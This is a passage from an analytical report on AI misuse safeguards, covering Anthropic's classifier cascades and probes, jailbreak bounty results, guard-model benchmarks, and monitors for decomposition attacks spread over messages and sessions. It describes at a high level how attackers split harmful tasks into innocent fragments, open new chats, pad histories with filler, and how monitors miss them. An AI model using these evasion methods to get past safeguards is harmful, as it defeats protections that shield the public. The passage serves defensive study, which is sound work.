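In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The decision then rests on

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

The table compares the four designs, with the computation of the older pair set to 100.

| Design | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
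|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the older pair. Part of the saving is unrelated to cascades or probes, because a newer classifier model and better engineering had already cut the computation for exchange classification to a third. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) puts the final overhead at roughly 1 percent of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. With overhead that low, computation is no longer much of an argument against inline blocking, at least for a provider that has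 access to its model's activations and a narrow category to block.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic says the final system's rate of 0.05 percent is an 87 percent drop from the original system, but this compares it with the 0.38 percentage points from the small 2025 sample. Anthropic's later version of the older pair refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the drop from that is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The measurements also come from different periods. For the final system, Anthropic scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores. The 0.05 percent is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, because it includes any requests the system was right to flag.

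### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. After 30 hours of work, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that succeeds on six or seven of the eight questions. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a domain, and this attack would meet that definition.

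The ranking of the four designs is also uncertain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been only as strong as the older pair, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. Assuming that discoveries occur at random and at a steady rate, they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it had been only as strong as the exchange classifier, they would have found one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions partway through the series, and the four designs did not all protect the same model. The results are consistent with either a large or a modest gain in robustness.

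Test results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty program found no attack that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Do larger and slower classifiers catch more?

Log review can use large, slow models because nobody is waiting for the answer. The benefit depends on whether these models detect more misuse. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes from one model family on the same data, and at a fixed false positive rate the larger ones consistently caught more.

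Cunningham, Peng and colleagues complicated this finding. They tried to detect requests about biological weapons from prompts alone. In one method, they retrained only the last layer of the protected model as a classifier and shared the rest of the model's computation. This classifier performed about as well as a separate one a quarter the size of the protected model, while adding roughly one layer of computation. Retraining more layers brought no clear gain. A probe that added almost no computation did at least as well as a separate classifier that used 2 percent as much computation as the protected model.

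The size of the underlying model evidently mattered in these tests, but an inline check can use the large model it protects instead of a separate one. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous lines in a long document barely change the average. Taking the highest value of a moving average as the final score fixed much of that. The exact costs in the study are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret. Also, nobody attacked these classifiers directly.

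Google DeepMind reached similar results for cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. In its cascade, the probe clears requests that score below one threshold and flags those that score above another, and a language model decides the cases in between. When the language model handled about 8 percent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The paper also reports that a cascade can outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. By the cost formula above, that would mean using Flash on at most about 2 percent of requests.

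Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the DeepMind researchers changed the architecture so that the highest-scoring tokens decided the result. None of their techniques did much against attackers who adapted to the defense. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. DeepMind's result is a reason to be careful with that claim, although the two companies tested different systems against different kinds of misuse.

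Small changes can still improve probes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added an instruction to classify the request, then took the probe's reading. This improved detection on benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data. An instruction that named no criterion still helped the probe rank requests, but naming the actual criterion helped most when false positives had to be rare.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five commercial guard products from several developers with six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts. All six general models ranked above all five products. One product, LLM Guard, caught 79.9 percent of harmful requests inside a jailbreak but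 only 0.2 percent of those asked plainly, evidently because it had learned to recognize the jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests.

The ranking is less decisive than it looks. Half of the BELLS score rewards a low false positive rate, so a product that never flagged anything would get 0.5 out of 1. The weakest general model beat the best product by 0.825 to 0.820, well within the margins of error, and that product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt. Some of the other products were built to detect jailbreaks, not harmful content in general. A post with the same title, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, also reports that a vote among three general models raised the best detection rate from 90 to 94 percent on a sample of 100 prompts, but a provider would have to run three large models on each request.

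A year later, specialized products had caught up with general models on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best small guard model, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9 percent of plainly harmful requests with no false positives. The best general model caught 93.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. General models kept their lead on jailbreaks, mainly because the specialized products raised so many false alarms. The median product wrongly flagged 50.4 percent of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, compared with 14.2 percent for the median general model.

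Newer or larger general models rarely caught more jailbreaks than others in the same family, but most had fewer false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7 percent of jailbreaks and its predecessor 76.6 percent, while the false positive rate fell from 25.6 percent in the predecessor to 14.4 percent in Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also had fewer false positives than GPT-5.2, but it caught fewer jailbreaks. Every class of system shared some weaknesses. For example, when attackers drew the words of a request as pictures made of keyboard characters, the median system caught 11.6 percent of the attempts.

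This suggests that a bigger model is worth paying for in log review mostly because it flags fewer harmless conversations for staff to read. It may not find many more cases of misuse unless it also receives more context than the inline classifier had.

### Computing cost and delay are different things

A defense can need a lot of extra computation without delaying the response. A provider can run a separate classifier on its own chips while the protected model processes the same prompt, and if the classifier is much smaller, it will usually finish first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues make this point about a classifier that might add 25 percent to the computation. If that addition affects users at all, it does so through the price. Their retrained layer needs little computation, but it can delay the first word because the protected model has to process an added instruction.

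In a cascade, the second classifier delays only the exchanges escalated to it. If it takes one second and the provider holds the answer until it finishes, escalating 5.5 percent of exchanges adds an average delay of 0.055 seconds, but about one exchange in 18 waits the full second. Chemists would probably wait more often than novelists, because Anthropic's probe flagged more legitimate scientific requests than its separate classifier did.

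When a provider checks an answer in progress, a probe's score is ready as soon as the model has processed a token. A separate classifier has to process that token afterwards, so it runs at least one step behind, and the provider has to choose between the synchronous and asynchronous modes described earlier.

Anthropic has not published how much delay these classifiers add. Sharma and colleagues list a short wait before the first token among their design requirements, but they don't report measuring it. Cunningham and colleagues report no measurement for the 2026 system either, and the earlier study of probes discusses delay without giving figures. The figures of 23.7 percent and roughly 1 percent measure computation and can't be converted into seconds.

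Waibl and colleagues measured delay. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds to check a request and 0.13 seconds to check an answer, while GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds to check an answer. Almost every specialized product stayed under half a second, but only one general model did. On jailbreak detection, the median general model was up to 37 times slower than the median specialized product. These times depend on the hardware and the test machine's location, and the times for models the researchers ran themselves exclude network delay. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialized ones were still about three times faster on ordinary moderation.

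A one-second delay matters little when a user is waiting for a long essay, but it adds up when an agent calls the model hundreds of times in a row. If each of 200 answers had to wait 1.12 seconds for a check, the task would take almost four minutes longer. A 0.13-second check would add 26 seconds.

Log review can save money because requests can wait to be processed in batches. In the same benchmark, batching cut the cost of running Qwen3Guard from about 13 cents per thousand requests to less than half a cent. A busy live service can batch some of its checks too, but only as long as users will tolerate the delay.

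### Limits of the experiments

Red-teaming shows how much effort one group spent without success, and other attackers may have more time or better tools. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that UK AISI had found ways around every system it tested, although its testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak over successive models. In 2026, AISI researchers found that repeated automated attempts can defeat checks that examine one exchange at a time, and they recommended monitoring batches of traffic for suspicious patterns.

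The tests also measure detail, which is only a rough stand-in for danger. Sharma and colleagues found that many successful reports involved rewording the question until it was nearly innocent, or getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Such answers can score well and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. But an answer with less than half the detail of an unguarded model's answer could contain the one step that an attacker was missing. None of these studies checked whether a person could do more in a laboratory with the answers than without them.

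Results for one kind of misuse may not carry over to another. Few people need instructions for purifying a nerve agent, so a classifier can block that subject while refusing few legitimate requests. The DeepMind researchers chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests there closely resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent for weapons is weak evidence of how often a filter for malware or fraud would refuse legitimate users.

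A sound classifier can also fail because of the software around it. During the first red-teaming program, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A benchmark that feeds text straight to a classifier would miss this kind of fault.

Real traffic shows how often a system refuses, but it cannot give a miss rate because nobody knows how many harmful requests it contains. The miss rates come from attacks that researchers collected or paid for, most of them aimed at a fixed list of questions. The tests also provide little evidence about decomposition attacks. The researchers did not give the same traffic to a log reviewer in any of these experiments, so the results cannot show how much of what the classifiers stopped a reviewer would have found a day later.

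## Experiments on misuse spread over many messages

Suppose a provider prohibits help with planning surprise parties. A user asks for restaurants with a private room for twenty people, then for a message inviting Anna to a quiet dinner there on Friday at eight, and then for a message asking eighteen friends to arrive by half past seven. Plenty of people send each of these requests for other reasons, so a classifier that receives one message at a time cannot block this user without blocking those people too. Better training would not help, because their requests are worded the same way. Someone reading all three requests would notice that Anna expects a quiet dinner and that eighteen people will get there before her.

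Pramod and colleagues express the problem with two probabilities. If h is the harmful goal, m_t the newest message and τ_{t−1} everything before it, then in an ideal decomposition attack

P(h | m_t) ≈ 0, but P(h | τ_{t−1}, m_t) → 1.

The newest message is almost no evidence of the goal by itself, but nearly conclusive evidence when combined with the earlier ones.

Real attacks fall short of this ideal, but splitting up a task can get answers out of well-guarded models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote fifty multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and small models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly, and 18.7 percent with the best of four jailbreak methods. When a small model without safeguards broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put them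 to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it got 50.6 percent right. Ordinary jailbreaks did as well or better against several models that refused less, so attackers gain most from splitting up requests when the model is most likely to refuse direct ones.

Fragments are also harder to classify than jailbreak prompts. The same team measured this by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on fragments. Training it on examples of the exact attacks raised its scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Models also rarely refuse fragments. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models fragments of 600 harmful tasks, and the models refused 3 percent outright and another 7 percent in part.

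### Reading the whole conversation

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested an early remedy in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each new input, a language model receives all the user's messages and tool results so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team found that this works well even with cheap models. However, their scoring counts any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable as correct, so a monitor is not penalized for flagging an attack at its very start.

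Pramod and colleagues used those tasks to build a benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. It draws on 582 harmful tasks, which Chen's team had split into three to thirteen requests each, and 583 harmless multi-step tasks. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, played the agent and generated the result of every tool call. The researchers also made a harder version of each attack by inserting harmless requests between the harmful ones. Another 2,828 transcripts cover prompt injection, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions.

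Each monitor was set to flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts. A monitor that received only the agent's newest message flagged 78 percent of the decomposition attacks, while one that received the whole conversation flagged 96 percent. The two also had different instructions, with the first rating the agent's action and the second rating the tasks taken together. A third monitor allows a fairer comparison with the first because it received the whole conversation but rated only the agent's latest action. It flagged 94 percent, so most of the improvement came from the added context.

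Seeing the whole conversation also helped more than using a bigger model. On the standard version of the attacks, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters flagged 89.5 percent when it had the whole conversation. A 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation flagged 83.6 percent when given only the newest message. Having the monitor reason at length before giving its score made little difference. With Chen's basic prompt, it raised recall from 94.4 to 94.9 percent on Gemma and left it at 96 percent on a newer Qwen model, although the limit on the monitor's output rose from 30 tokens to 600. Generating that extra text would delay an inline check.

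Mixing in harmless requests, as in the harder version, lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points compared with the standard version. But Gemma wrote all these transcripts, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors. The researchers say a good score here shows little about how well a monitor would resist a deliberate adversary.

The monitor's instructions mattered most for prompt injection. The monitor that rated overall intent had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the harmless transcripts also contained the injected instruction, which the agent ignored. The monitor that rated the agent's action was given the same history and had an AUC of 0.985.

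### Alarms that come too early

A flag is most useful if it comes while the harm can still be stopped. The benchmark therefore checks whether a monitor's first flag falls within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the goal. In decomposition attacks, the median window is ten messages long.

The table shows the results with Gemma as the monitor. For recall and for the best-case timing, the researchers chose whichever threshold gave the best result within the 10 percent limit. For the last three columns, they set the threshold beforehand using separate harmless transcripts, as a provider would have to.

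| What the monitor received and rated | Attacks flagged | First flag in window, best case | In window, fixed threshold | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest agent message; its action | 78% | 33% | 33% | 44% | 1% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 96% | 17% | 4% | 89% | 1% |
| Whole conversation; latest action | 94% | 43% | 21% | 74% | 1% |
| Quotes picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 38% | 52% | 2% |

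The monitor with the best timing used two model calls. The first picked out suspicious quotations, and the second scored only those quotations and the original task, not the full history. Even with the most favorable threshold, the monitor's first flag came at a useful moment in only half of the attacks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and late flags were rare for every monitor.

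The intent monitor's timing was better than the 17 percent figure suggests. The monitor also ran on the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Such a flag falls one message outside the window, but its timing is nearly ideal for inline blocking. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's own messages, the figure rose to 41 percent.

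Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the remaining early flags. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, searching for a target's login details or collecting public information about a private person. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the error was in the label, which came too late, rather than in the monitor. One had no basis in the conversation.

Stopping an attacker during preparation does no harm to anyone else, but a provider does not know how a conversation will continue. A company's security trainer may draft a phishing email for a staff exercise and go no further, and an inline block at that point would interrupt legitimate work. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this would happen, because its harmless transcripts are ordinary tasks rather than innocent versions of the same preparation. In the surprise-party example, a monitor that flagged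 Anna's invitation would correctly identify this user, but nearly all its other alarms about dinner invitations would be false.

In log review, the same flag is useful because a reviewer can read on to find out whether the trainer stopped at the draft or the agent went on to send it. When the researchers also counted flags raised up to four messages before the window, the best monitor's share rose from 50 to 63 percent, and with sixteen messages it reached 86 percent. A reviewer who followed up such a flag would therefore often find the harmful step a little further on, but probably after the agent had already taken it, since an agent can get through ten messages long before anyone opens the log. To prevent the harm, the provider would have to pause the agent at the flagged step, which would again burden the trainer.

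These timing figures are less certain than the recall figures. Claude Opus 5 labeled the message where each harmful commitment began. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labeled 40 of the transcripts and marked the same message in 27. The two models' labels often differed on whether a given action was harmful.

### Requests the model was about to refuse

The benchmark also includes 1,644 copies of attacks in which the agent ends by refusing. In one set, the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have made its first harmful commitment, so it never does anything harmful. Gemma still flagged 28 percent of these transcripts when it received only the newest message. With the whole conversation, it flagged 47 percent when rating the latest action and about 95 percent when rating overall intent. The thresholds were set to flag at most 10 percent of ordinary harmless transcripts.

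The intent monitor gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. It apparently treated a refusal that mentioned fraud as confirmation that the user wanted to commit fraud. Most of the flags, however, came earlier in the conversation.

Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as errors because their benchmark scores what the agent does. That makes sense for inline blocking, where stopping a conversation the model is about to end anyway gains little and may cut off an innocent user earlier than necessary. It makes less sense for log review, where a reviewer would want to know about someone who spent six requests working toward a fraud and was refused at the seventh, because that person may try again in a new chat with different wording.

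### What a 10 percent limit means

The 10 percent limit is far looser than the refusal rates providers accept in live services. Anthropic's final classifier system for weapons flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. If conversations had seven exchanges each and false flags were independent, that rate would affect about 0.35 percent of conversations. Under the same assumptions, a monitor that wrongly flagged 10 percent of conversations would flag about 1.5 percent of exchanges, thirty times Anthropic's rate.

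This conversion is only a rough guide, because false flags tend to cluster. Anthropic measured its rate on all kinds of real traffic, using a filter for one narrow subject, while the benchmark covers agent tasks and many types of harm. A flag in the benchmark could also lead to a human check, which would burden the user less than a refusal.

Many of these monitors can't use a stricter threshold. If a monitor gives its maximum score to 5 percent of harmless conversations, any threshold low enough to flag anything will also flag those. When the limit on flagged harmless conversations was 2 percent, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type tested on Gemma had no usable threshold.

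A provider can at least choose the threshold in a way that controls false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a sample of n conversations known to be safe. They take the most sensitive threshold for which

(n/(n+1))·R + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε,

where R is the share of the sample that the monitor flags and ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. On average over possible samples, the rate on new conversations then stays at or below ε, provided that they resemble the sample. Even if the monitor flags nothing in the sample, n must be at least 1/ε − 1. Nine safe conversations are enough for a limit of 10 percent, but a limit of 0.05 percent needs at least 1,999.

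The method limits how often the monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses misuse. Schirmer and colleagues tested it on conversations in which people had attacked a chat model over several turns. At each turn, Llama Guard rated the conversation so far. The false alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the monitor always caught fewer than 80 percent of the unsafe conversations. It tended to raise alarms earlier than more elaborate statistical tests that used the same scores.

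### Linking separate conversations

All the monitors described so far lose their advantage if the user opens a new chat for each request. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. They gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and assembling a firebomb. The models received the steps in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. An attack counted as a success if the combined output met at least half the points on a checklist. The average success rate was 19 percent with a single prompt, 26 percent in one conversation and 37 percent across sessions. For two of the nine models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

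Isak and Dressman then compared three ways of catching such users, all with the same language model as judge. Judging each session separately caught 44.6 percent of them. Judging the 20 most suspicious messages from across all of a user's sessions caught 72 percent, and Isak and Dressman's own method, Magnet, caught 75 percent.

Magnet uses expert-written lists of the components that each kind of attack needs. For the surprise party, the list might contain a private room, a misleading invitation and a message to the other guests. After each session, the judge marks which components the model's answers supplied, and the system adds them to a permanent record for that user. It raises a flag once the record covers a large enough share of any list. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing to the record, so an attacker can't push old evidence out by flooding the system with messages. In one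 test, when the researchers copied one session's messages 25 times, recall fell from 59 to 43 percent for the 20-message method and from 73 to 66 percent for Magnet.

Linking the sessions produced most of the improvement, and Magnet's way of storing evidence added much less. If about half of the 336 test cases were attacks, the gap between 72 and 75 percent amounts to about five attacks. The permanent record could also cause problems that a short test would not reveal. Over a year, a web developer who builds login pages, writes password-reset emails and sets up servers could build up a record containing most of the components of a phishing kit. Magnet also can only find attacks for which someone has written a list.

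Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used a buffer of each user's 30 most suspicious requests, taken from a history of up to 400. The buffer keeps harmful requests that would drop out of an ordinary window of recent messages if an attacker sent enough harmless filler. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a specially trained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The larger general model evidently made better use of the history. Filler still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

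A provider can also search for related requests by meaning. Ordinary similarity search works poorly for this because the parts of one plan may have little in common. Liao and colleagues give the example of questions about ticket security features, home printing, listing photos and resale sites, which together might help someone sell fake concert tickets. They trained a small search model to place requests with the same purpose close together. A language model then judges each new request along with its closest matches.

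With one match, Llama-3.1-8B recognized 49.5 percent of the harmful requests in the test, and with five it recognized 76.5 percent. With five random requests from the same plan, it recognized 77.5 percent, but a real system could not know which requests belonged to the same plan. A larger judge was not reliably better. With five matches, Qwen3-14B recognized 58.5 percent, compared with 72 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version, although the larger model's flags were correct more often.

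Finding the right matches gets harder as similar requests accumulate. In a pool of 50,000 real user messages, the search model's top result belonged to the right plan about 96 percent of the time. This fell to 77 percent when the researchers added five closely related requests from other plans for each search. In the hardest condition, the search models they compared did worse on harmful requests, finding a correct top match for 51 to 62 percent of them, compared with 88 to 96 percent of harmless ones. A wrong match can combine unrelated questions and make an innocent user look guilty. Liao and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to choose cases for further checking, not as a complete defense.

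Few published studies test monitors that link separate conversations, and even fewer test them across accounts. Magnet and the 30-request buffer both assume that the provider can trace every session to one user. Liao's search uses only the text of the requests, so it could in principle link different accounts, but the researchers did not test an attacker who used several. The clustering system of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compares traffic from different accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address, but leave testing to future work. None of the three experiments in this group used a provider's own logs, so they don't show how often such attacks occur or how many innocent users a linked search would flag.

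### Gains from context and gains from waiting

The improvement from 78 to 94 percent in the benchmark came from context alone. Both monitors ran after each of the agent's messages and could have blocked the next step. The 30-request buffer and the search for related requests can also run in real time, since each needs about one extra judgment per new request. A provider needs stored history to get these gains, but it does not have to wait until the conversation ends.

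Monitoring with full context takes less computation if the monitor waits until the conversation ends. In a conversation of n equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes n(n+1)/2 messages' worth of text. For 28 messages, about the average for the harmless transcripts, that is 406 messages' worth, compared with 28 for one reading at the end. Reusing earlier computation or using a short buffer would narrow the gap. Log review needs only the single reading, so it can use the saved computation to run a better model or read more of the user's past conversations.

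In this benchmark, waiting until an attack was over would have added little to detection. At the fixed threshold, only 1 percent of the intent monitor's first flags came after the agent had carried out the goal, and 6 percent of attacks never triggered a flag. But each attack happened in a single conversation, so the evidence was in one place before the harm was complete. A campaign spread over several accounts may become recognizable only afterwards, when a later request, a shared payment card or a victim's complaint links its parts.

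What the user wants also affects how much an inline check with history can prevent. If the agent itself has to send the stolen data, blocking any earlier step protects the data. If the user is collecting information and the check blocks the fifth of seven questions, they already have four answers and may be able to get the other three from another model.

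## What providers disclose about running both

Companies' own documents are the main source on how much they rely on each defense in practice. Anthropic has published the most. In May 2025 it planned to use both defenses against weapons misuse, but nine months later it had largely dropped one of them.

### Anthropic's plan of May 2025

Anthropic wrote the plan for Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it could not rule out significant help to a novice seeking a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its policy required protection against persistent attempts at misuse. The company argued that nobody could yet quantify that risk, so it set a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to a weapon and placing significant obstacles in them.

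Anthropic's real-time classifiers were the main obstacle to misuse. It also planned to run more powerful classifiers offline, to search past traffic for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. It intended to include traffic from its bug bounty participants, outsiders it pays to break its defenses. Because Anthropic knows these people are attacking the model, the exercise would have measured how many successful attackers log review can spot. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report doesn't give that figure, which is needed to judge what log review adds to real-time blocking.

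Even in 2025, log review played little part in Anthropic's argument. When the company explained why it expected to notice a new public jailbreak quickly, it cited the bounty program, its own red-teaming and the firms it hires to watch forums and black markets. It did not cite offline monitoring, although the plan has a separate heading for it as a possible way to find jailbreaks that people actually use.

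### The change of emphasis in February 2026

Anthropic's 2026 risk report repeats the previous year's description of offline monitoring and adds that the company has de-emphasized the measure because "we haven't found it to be actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic doesn't disclose how many conversations the offline classifiers flagged, how many jailbreaks they found or how many accounts it closed as a result. Based on the wording, it may still be doing some monitoring.

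The decision is odd because Anthropic assumes that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Reviewers would have time to interrupt a project that long, which is a reason to keep reviewing logs. Anthropic's stated objection is about what its staff could do with the results in practice.

The difficulty might be the work of investigating each flag. A bounty participant hands over a working prompt and can explain it, whereas someone reviewing a flagged conversation about, say, growing a virus still has to find out whether the user is a student, whether the answer was dangerous and whether the same wording would work again. Since very few people try to build biological weapons, most of these inquiries would find nothing. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was the problem.

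Monitoring could seem useless because there was almost no misuse to find, or because the offline classifiers missed the same exchanges as the inline ones. The second is likely if Anthropic built both from similar models and training data. Without the missing figures, an outsider can't tell which happened.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude gives some idea of the practical trade-off. It looks for deception or sabotage by models rather than misuse by customers, but it works the same way as log review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the company's August 2026 account. Claude models read large samples of past work, a further stage removes common false alarms and ranks the rest, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. The filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct alarms. A company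 reviewing customers' conversations for weapons misuse would face a similar choice between too many flags to read and a filter that discards many of the correct ones.

### Would a weapons project take months of help?

Anthropic assumes that a user would need months of help with a project, so it tries hardest to stop jailbreaks that work on most questions in the field and leave the answers accurate and detailed. A jailbreak that works only for an afternoon, or that makes the model's answers much worse, would not be enough to finish the project.

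Anthropic says it isn't confident about whether a single session might be enough. Two of its own trials are relevant to the question.

In the first trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on a detailed rubric. Participants who had only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent. All participants still ran into critical failures. The trial can't show whether months of follow-up questions would have fixed the remaining errors, as Anthropic's assumption implies, or whether a better model could have fixed them within the same two days.

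The second trial used a newer model and more skilled people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model sold with and without its strictest safeguards. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

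These participants were scientists working on a beneficial task who only had to write plans, so the result doesn't show that a novice could build anything after a weekend with the model. It does suggest that the useful help a model can give in a day or two is growing quickly. This matters less for projects with harder laboratory work, because growing and testing an organism takes the same time however good the plan is. But the user may not need to ask the model anything more during that time.

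thezvi objects to the assumption on other grounds. Somebody working on a weapon may be stuck at only one or two points, and a single conversation could be enough to get past them. On this view the total number of answers a project needs is a poor guide to the risk, since most of the answers may be available elsewhere and only a few make the difference.

Anthropic replies that its classifiers are meant to block brief requests too, and that many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers much worse. It concedes that it has less confidence in its safeguards if short interactions are enough for misuse. Most of the remaining protection would then have to come from the inline classifiers.

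### How often a universal jailbreak is available

Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it could fix them quickly. It also expected few people to look for them, because the classifiers cover a narrow subject and legitimate scientists can apply for an exemption.

Even if the forecast is right, it is less reassuring than it might seem. Suppose somebody works on a project for 60 days and can send 40 requests on any day when a public jailbreak works. If one works one day in ten, that person gets 240 answers over six days. If one works one day in five, they get 480. Both totals are well above the dozens that Anthropic thinks a project needs. Waiting for a working jailbreak slows the user down, but a patient person could save up questions. The forecast is reassuring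 mainly if each question depends on the previous answer, or if the jailbreak makes the answers worse.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no time in more than six months when such a jailbreak had been publicly available. That is encouraging, but six months is a short record for rare events. If public jailbreaks appeared at random about once every two months, there would still be a 5 percent chance of none in six months. At that rate, if each fix took ten days, a jailbreak would be available about one day in six, which is within the range Anthropic forecast. If each fix took three days, it would be about one day in twenty. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how quickly the company can fix a jailbreak once it appears.

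The record also covers only jailbreaks that somebody could find with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic's contractors found none in the private forums and markets they tried to enter, but the company says it can't tell whether none existed or the contractors didn't get into the right places. A user who finds a universal jailbreak alone and tells nobody would not appear in a forum, a market or a bounty report. That user's conversations would still be in Anthropic's logs, unless a contract prevented the company from keeping them. Offline monitoring was the measure in the 2025 plan best placed to find such a person, and Anthropic has de-emphasized it.

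Anthropic considers this case plausible but not the most likely. It argues that extensive red-teaming has found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak may also block unreported ones.

### How long repairs take

Retraining a classifier can be fast. In 2025, Anthropic tested a method in which a language model writes many variations of a reported jailbreak and engineers train the classifier on them. The company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, trained on variations of the older half and tested on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but releasing it to customers could take days.

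The retraining also raised the classifier's false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought it could reverse this by adding more harmless biology to the training data, but that takes time, so a company that wants to avoid annoying scientists has a reason to wait before releasing a fix.

Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned about privately, through bounties and outside testers, and was still working on the most recent one when it published the February report. The report doesn't include how long the fixes took or why they were slow. Anthropic says its response speed depends partly on whether a jailbreak is widely known and how a fix would affect legitimate users, so private jailbreaks may have had a lower priority. That is reasonable if only the person who reported the weakness knows about it, but riskier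 if an attacker has also found it and kept it secret.

Anthropic has published dates for one repair to Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after the models' release. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 30 it announced that the controls had been lifted and that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

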